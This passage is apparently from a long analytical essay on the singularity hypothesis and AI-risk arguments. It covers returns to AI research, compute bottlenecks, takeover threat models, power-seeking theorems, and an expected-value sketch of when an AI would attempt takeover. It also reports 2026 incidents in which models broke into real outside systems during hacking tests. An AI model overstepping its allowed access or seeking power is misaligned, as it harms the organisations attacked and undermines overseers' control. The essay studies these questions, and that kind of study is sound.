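Whether growth accelerates has little effect on how long the tenfold gain takes, but an enormous effect on the thousandfold one. The time to a tenfold gain depends much more on how long the first doubling takes. If that is six months instead of one month, a tenfold gain at r = 0.8 takes almost two years, which is no longer very fast.

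### Do copies add up like researchers?

When Kirk-Giannini shared the paper online, a critic disputed its default assumption that γ = 1, which means that twice the effective compute gives twice as many AI researchers. The critic argued that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two people, because each new person brings different ideas and training, whereas the copies are identical. The critic added that AI systems need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy.

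Kirk-Giannini replied that extra copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task was the wrong comparison. He asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that hired people instead would draw on a limited pool of talent, so each new recruit would on average be worse than the last. He concluded that γ was approximately 1.

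The critic accepted that a couple of duplications would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to have all of Ava's blind spots. The two are closer on this point than they seem, but they disagree about what happens after a great deal of copying, which matters more for a thousandfold gain than for a tenfold one. The critic's other point, that five copies don't produce ideas five times as good, is harder to answer, because some research problems need a better researcher and can't be solved by any number of ordinary ones.

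The critic also questioned two numbers in the draft's estimates of r, which came from a study of several kinds of software. He or she pointed out that the draft gave 1.51 for linear programming where the study's median was 1.077, and that the lower end of the 90% interval should have been 0.82, not 0.082. Kirk-Giannini accepted the second correction. He also explained that he had meant to use the study's simpler "naive" estimates, so a figure of 1.58 should have been 1.66. The corrected interval runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so it still includes both slowing and accelerating growth.

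A rough calculation by Ryan Greenblatt went through a similar revision. He put the chance of a software-only singularity at about 50%, which he defined as a gain in effective compute of more than 500-fold above the existing trend. A reader reworked his figures, with algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, hardware growing fourfold and research labour 1.6-fold, and with computing power contributing 40% of the research input and labour 60%. With hardware held fixed, the equivalent of r came out at 0.9. Greenblatt agreed with the correction, but by then he thought that doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research labour about fourfold, which would double the result to 1.8. In the model above, that change turns slowing growth into an explosion, but it reduces the time needed for a tenfold gain only from 3.6 to 2.0 times the length of the first doubling.

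### Sevilla's objection from economics

Jaime Sevilla raised a broader version of the feedback argument in the 2024 discussion of Harris's summary. He argued that leading models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth even when innovation has steeply diminishing returns, provided that AI can do most economically useful tasks and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. More output then funds more workers, who produce more output and more ideas. Sevilla thought growth could reach up to ten times the rate of today's leading economies even if AI took no part in scientific research, or could not do every task.

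Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle: "of course they aren't: just strengthen your growth assumptions proportionally". He said they were one of five reasons to demand a strong argument. He also said that his paper was about a technological singularity, not an economic one, and that a tenfold jump in the growth rate would be accelerated growth, not accelerating growth.

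The first part of this answer is fair, but the second narrows what his critique covers. In this exchange Thorstad adopted a stricter usage than his paper's, one that leaves out exponential growth, so his critique would not apply to AI that doubled every month for a year. And a growth rate that jumps to a higher level and stays there for a while is exactly what fast but limited growth means. In a note in the paper, he likewise separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

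Sevilla's argument also has a gap, since the economy can grow and add AI workers without those workers becoming more intelligent. Another commenter thought the step from economic growth to greater intelligence was small, because given hyperbolic growth in the economy, a very large rise in intelligence would seem "kind of boring rather than extraordinary". This is a reasonable point about the burden of proof, since how surprising a claim is depends on what one already expects. But it will not persuade anyone who finds the economic forecast itself extraordinary.

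### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, makes the most developed case for acceleration. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. It estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, midway between about eight months for training language models and about four for running them. Software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in the model means that r is above 1.

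Forethought also expects a jump in speed before any acceleration. Soon after AI could replace human researchers, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. This jump matters more for limited growth than the value of r does, because it shortens the first doubling. However, the historical evidence is uneven. Image recognition took about 15 months per doubling, but close to half of the classes of algorithm across computer science hardly improved over several decades.

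Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, addresses the problem that the critic of copying raised. In simple models, some number of first-year computer science students can always replace one brilliant researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible and therefore divides progress into efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires the return on both to exceed 1.

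From recent data, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. When the simulations are divided into fifths by the speed of efficiency progress, the share with an explosion rises from 0% in the slowest fifth to 85% in the fastest. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten. The simulations test for acceleration that sustains itself indefinitely, so some of the 51% without an explosion could still include a fast tenfold gain.

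Cunningham and colleagues reach a less favourable result for the present. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived. Their test also partly answers Thorstad's doubt about sublinear growth. Even if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds only a fixed number of points, each point can raise research productivity by a fixed percentage. A tenfold increase in efficiency would make research about ten times as productive at 15% per point, and almost four times as productive at 9%. In the simple model with β = 1, the 9% estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.6. A tenfold gain would then take about five times as long as the first doubling, and a thousandfold gain about fifty times as long.

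The 9% figure may already be out of date, since Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a figure of roughly four times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. None of these figures measures how much faster the research as a whole is advancing, but they all suggest an increase.

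### The limit that computing power sets

Automated researchers would need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If extra researchers cannot make up for a shortage of experiments, a huge automated workforce on a fixed stock of chips will mostly wait for results. Tadepalli's estimates do not account for this problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds training data as another possible limit.

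Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure how well labour can replace computing power in frontier AI research. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. When a second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two become strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution close to zero. Better or more numerous AI researchers then achieve little unless the supply of computing power also grows. The data are too limited to decide between the models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

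This form of Thorstad's bottleneck argument most threatens limited growth, because it could prevent the initial jump in speed. Greenblatt guesses that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. With the corresponding split of 40% for computing power and 60% for labour, a hundredfold increase in research labour on fixed hardware makes research about 16 times faster. If the second model is right, the same increase makes research hardly any faster, and even a tenfold gain has to wait for more chips or come at roughly the present pace.

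Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. This has happened in the past. But it helps only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, and the second model assumes that they can't.

Training time is another constraint, since a new AI system can take months to train. Forethought thinks that more efficient training could shorten each round. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects the time per round to reach a minimum. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last. But he finds it quite plausible that the percentage gain would stay constant, which would make growth exponential until it began to level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the length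 of the development cycle limits amplification once research is fast enough, and that rising difficulty can then end it. The total gain could still be large with a minimum time per round. If every round took three months and doubled AI's capability, a tenfold gain would take about ten months and a thousandfold gain two and a half years.

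## What do AI-risk arguments lose without the singularity hypothesis?

On the forum LessWrong, a reader called Kajus objected to Thorstad's paper that AI doesn't need to improve itself recursively to become smart enough for the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence to apply to it. On this view, the worry remains even if the singularity hypothesis is false. Thorstad replied that his paper doesn't deny this, and that arguments using only those two premises are different and "would require separate treatment". He claims only that they are harder to make.

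Thorstad doesn't say how much harder it is to argue for AI risk without the singularity hypothesis. In forum comments, he explains that he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because he doesn't think their arguments give adequate grounds for any. *Against the singularity hypothesis* instead lists three things that anyone who drops the hypothesis has to explain: how AI could take control when others have time to respond, how less powerful AI could do enough damage, and why people should act on the threat now.

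### Time for rivals and governments

The more slowly powerful AI emerges, the harder it is for one system to become a singleton. Thorstad takes this point from Bostrom, who accepts that a slower transition gives other projects more time to compete and humanity more time to learn and react.

One reply is that a catastrophe doesn't require a singleton. Many AI systems could together push people aside, or people could gradually lose control, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In a discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, one participant argued that human reasoning is currently almost the only thing that steers the future, and that it will lose relative influence once machines can steer too, even if people benefit enormously. Another participant answered that someone could have written the same about human muscle a few centuries ago, and asked for reasons to think the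 harms would outweigh the benefits.

The comparison with muscle is imperfect, because people still decided what the engines were for. But a smaller share of control is not a catastrophe in itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who separates three notions of disempowerment and argues that many forms of it could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Anyone who argues from the gradual scenario therefore doesn't need a singleton, but has to show that the loss of control would be both permanent and terrible. The scenario with many cooperating systems requires the systems to have compatible goals. Copies of one model probably would, but models from rival companies might not, and people could have them monitor each other.

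Another reply is that growth can be much slower than an explosion and still too fast for governments. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a world of continuous, "medium-fast" progress, where some people have time to see the value of controlling a superintelligence and plan for it, but governments don't have time to respond. Suppose that AI capability doubles every three months. A law that takes a year to pass will then apply to systems sixteen times as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind when they drafted it. The people who run AI companies have the most to gain from that delay. The threat here is partly that people will seize power with the help of AI, which is a different argument from Bostrom's.

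Time also helps only if people use it. The EA Forum's *Summary* of Carlsmith's argument notes that the pressures that lead companies to deploy misaligned systems would also make it harder to correct those systems afterwards. For example, a company that releases a system because a competitor is about to do the same has a similar reason not to withdraw it. Slower growth makes a takeover by one runaway system much less likely, but how much it reduces the other dangers depends on politics and competition.

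### How much power is enough?

Bostrom's superintelligence has "cognitive superpowers", so there is little doubt that it could overpower humanity. Carlsmith relies on more ordinary abilities: hacking, making money, coordinating, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad objects that showing how these could lead to an existential catastrophe would take a much more sustained and detailed argument. He says Carlsmith does little to defend the claim that these abilities would let AI permanently disempower humanity by 2070.

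Thorstad uses nuclear weapons to illustrate how much harm an existential catastrophe would require. Experts increasingly agree, he writes, that even someone who deliberately used every existing warhead to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of causing one. Showing that AI could crash markets, manipulate people or misfire weapons is therefore not enough to establish an existential risk.

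The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a large enough disaster would wipe out humanity. It answers Carlsmith less well, because his argument is about control. After a nuclear war, the bombs would not stop survivors from rebuilding, whereas AI systems trying to stay in power could keep working against them. But this reply assumes that the systems could also keep their chips, power stations and factories running without human help, which takes more than hacking skill.

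One could meet the demand for detail by pointing to the quantity of AI labour instead of its quality. A commenter on Kruus's *Summary* conceded that economic arguments for rapid growth don't show that AI will be orders of magnitude smarter than people. But they may show that AI will supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people, which the commenter thought could play much of the same role in the argument for risk. The extra labour would help with business and lobbying, although quantity can't always replace ability.

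Power can also change hands without violence. A commenter on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* imagines AI systems inventing an ideology so compelling that people willingly starve to feed the robot economy, or bribing politicians to legalise heat pollution and then covering the ocean floor with factories until the oceans boil. The commenter calls these extreme cases and says there are many milder ones. The examples show that a lawful, peaceful transfer of power need not be voluntary, but they don't provide the evidence Thorstad asks for that such a transfer would happen.

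In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

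So at least one of the abilities on Carlsmith's list already exists to some degree, and the developers failed to contain it. But the models were carrying out hacking exercises that people had set them, and there is no sign that they were trying to gain power for themselves. Breaking into a company's computers is also far from controlling the company, let alone a country. The incidents make Carlsmith's premise about capable systems more plausible, but they do little to show that such systems could disempower humanity, which is the claim Thorstad disputes.

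### Does slower mean later?

Thorstad gives two reasons why a distant threat is less urgent. Safety research on today's systems may be useless for future ones, just as safety methods for older, logic-based expert systems would be of little use for deep learning. Future generations will also know more, have more money and, if all goes well, have fewer problems such as extreme poverty to deal with first.

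Both reasons are sensible, but they depend on when dangerous AI arrives. Even with slow growth, that could be soon if AI is already close to a dangerous level. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found a version of the argument among two of its speakers. That version explicitly assumes that general intelligence will need major breakthroughs beyond deep learning and that the risk may be centuries away. Dung, by contrast, argues in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that the speed of recent advances and the level AI has already reached suggest that people could build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100.

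Several forecasts from November 2026 are much shorter than that. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

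Even 2040 is well within the careers of people who work on AI safety today, so on any of these forecasts they cannot leave the problem to a later generation. Thorstad's point about obsolete research is stronger. In 2012, fourteen years before these forecasts, large language models did not exist, and a safety researcher could hardly have prepared for them in any detail.

The forecasts don't cleanly separate urgency from explosive growth, though. Erdil's 20% is explicitly about an intelligence explosion, and one of Patel's main reasons for the change of mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Someone who rejects the singularity hypothesis needs to check what growth the earliest dates assume before using them. A forecast of capable AI is also not a forecast of catastrophe, and only Christiano's of the three is about a takeover.

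Thorstad distrusts this kind of evidence. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast *Into AI Safety*, in the episode "Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad", he said that anyone who really knew where AI was heading would be trading on Wall Street. He was equally critical of sceptics who say AI will never do something that it then does six months later.

In the interview, Thorstad also raises a problem that the 2024 list of hurdles leaves out. Many longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, rely on what he calls the time of perils hypothesis. They put existential risk at 10% or 20% this century but expect it to fall by four or five orders of magnitude if humanity survives, and then to stay low for about a billion years. When he asks why it would fall, the answer he hears is that very intelligent AI will protect us from everything else. He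 replies that people who attribute such powers to AI without a singularity have to explain where the powers would come from.

The value of eliminating this century's risk depends heavily on how risky later centuries are. If every century is equally valuable, we can measure that value by the number of centuries it adds on average. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity survives four more on average, and eliminating this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 20% now but 10,000 times lower afterwards, eliminating this century's risk adds about 10,000 centuries.

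Rejecting the time of perils hypothesis would not make an AI catastrophe any less likely, and a one-in-five chance that everyone dies would still justify an enormous effort to prevent it. But without the hypothesis, there would be much less reason to rank a tiny reduction in that chance above saving lives now, the comparison Thorstad cares about most. The hypothesis also depends more on AI reaching a very high level of capability than on how quickly it gets there, although each extra century at 20% risk reduces the remaining chance of getting there by a fifth.

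### Would weaker AI still seek power?

Since 2024, Thorstad has mostly turned from whether AI could disempower humanity to whether it would try. He published *What power-seeking theorems do not show* as a working paper in November 2024 and developed its criticism in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The later paper's central distinction dates from 2023, when he criticised Carlsmith's report at length on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He wrote that more power would help almost any agent, even a toddler or a toad, but it doesn't follow that the agent will try to disempower humanity.

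In the 2026 paper, Thorstad divides instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization holds that some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit holds that they would seek them to such a degree that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The argument from power-seeking needs the last claim, but Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly offer support for the first. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

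Carlsmith replies to examples of this kind that how much power an agent seeks depends on how easily it can get it, as well as on what it wants. Few people devote their lives to making a billion dollars, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for that amount.

Suppose that an AI system rates a failed takeover at 0, a successful one at 100 and continued cooperation with people at 60. On average, it gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. A superintelligence that could take over in many ways would easily exceed 60%, but a system only somewhat better than people might not. Carlsmith sees no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AI that couldn't take over easily, only a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

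Giving up the singularity hypothesis also weakens arguments that AI would try to take over, because less powerful AI is less able to succeed and so has less reason to try. Thorstad makes a different objection: if a system cares enough about people to rate a successful takeover below 60, no chance of success is high enough to tempt it. That objection applies to a superintelligence too, so it threatens the original Bostrom-Yudkowsky argument as much as its successors. The gradual disempowerment argument avoids both problems because it doesn't assume that any AI wants power.

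It is therefore crucial how far an AI system's goals would have to go wrong. Thorstad notes that a system that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned but harmless. He grants that training can instil the wrong goals but doubts that the error would be large enough in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it refused on moral grounds.

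A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what an AI agent will do during a task. The models that broke into real companies in 2026 could presumably have explained why that was wrong, but they did it anyway. This weakens the inference from moral understanding to good behaviour, but it doesn't refute Thorstad's main point that no known AI has had goals nearly as misaligned as a catastrophe would require.

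Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will tend to seek power. The best-known result, from Alexander Turner and colleagues' *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), rests on a counting argument. In a simple example, a far-sighted agent can either shut down or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in for good. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in the other 18. The more options an agent would lose by shutting down, the larger the share of reward functions that favour staying on.

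Thorstad objects by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose 97 of the agent's 100 possible states are in Dreamland and are devoted to activities like counting sheep. The state with the highest reward is then in Dreamland in 97% of the possible reward orderings. By the same reasoning as in the shutdown argument, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay, so the threat would be easy to remove. A defender could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, and the argument about shutdown fails as well.

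He adds that training doesn't pick rewards at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the street and only a few ways to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. This is a convincing criticism of the theorem, but it gives little evidence of how reliably training produces decency in AI, which is what most people who worry about misalignment want to know. Tarsney (2025) is less critical in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal but thinks the claim may predict little, partly because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

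### Has Thorstad answered Kirk-Giannini and Davidson?

Thorstad gave his Into AI Safety interview three months after Kirk-Giannini and Davidson posted their defence of the weak singularity hypothesis. In it he complains about people who have been "peddling" a hypothesis by that name, though he doesn't name Kirk-Giannini and Davidson. As he describes it, these people now say only that AI will grow until it reaches general intelligence, and deny that anyone ever promised accelerating growth or orders of magnitude. He calls this "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion" and suspects that people use the word "weak" to back out of earlier claims.

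Thorstad has a point about the label, since his definition follows the one in a 2012 anthology on the singularity. But the more modest view is not new, since Chalmers's 2010 argument never required a rising growth rate. Saying that a claim needs a different discussion also gives no reason to reject it.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also make a case for strong growth, and they conclude in *Rebooting the Singularity* that both versions deserve serious attention. This directly challenges Thorstad's paper, and the interview doesn't address it. Thorstad mentions that Epoch AI and people at Open Philanthropy have built models that conflict with his view, but he doesn't discuss how the models work.

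*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* doesn't answer them either. Thorstad cites an earlier paper that Kirk-Giannini co-wrote, on why language agents might reduce existential risk, but he doesn't cite *Rebooting the Singularity*. He also cites his own singularity paper as a reason to doubt that anyone could build, by 2070, AI powerful enough to disempower humanity. That paper isn't enough to support this doubt, because its case against sustained acceleration doesn't rule out the more modest abilities in Carlsmith's first premise.

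Thorstad said in the interview that he has written only two papers on existential risk from AI because he thinks only the arguments about the singularity and power-seeking have become rigorous enough for an academic reply. He is also tired of being sent forum posts and chat logs. He reports that one journal rejected his paper on power-seeking theorems because its editor feared that even a critical article would lend the theorems legitimacy. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson wrote their paper for a journal and say they left out arguments based on made-up priors, so their paper is much closer to the kind of reply Thorstad has been asking for.
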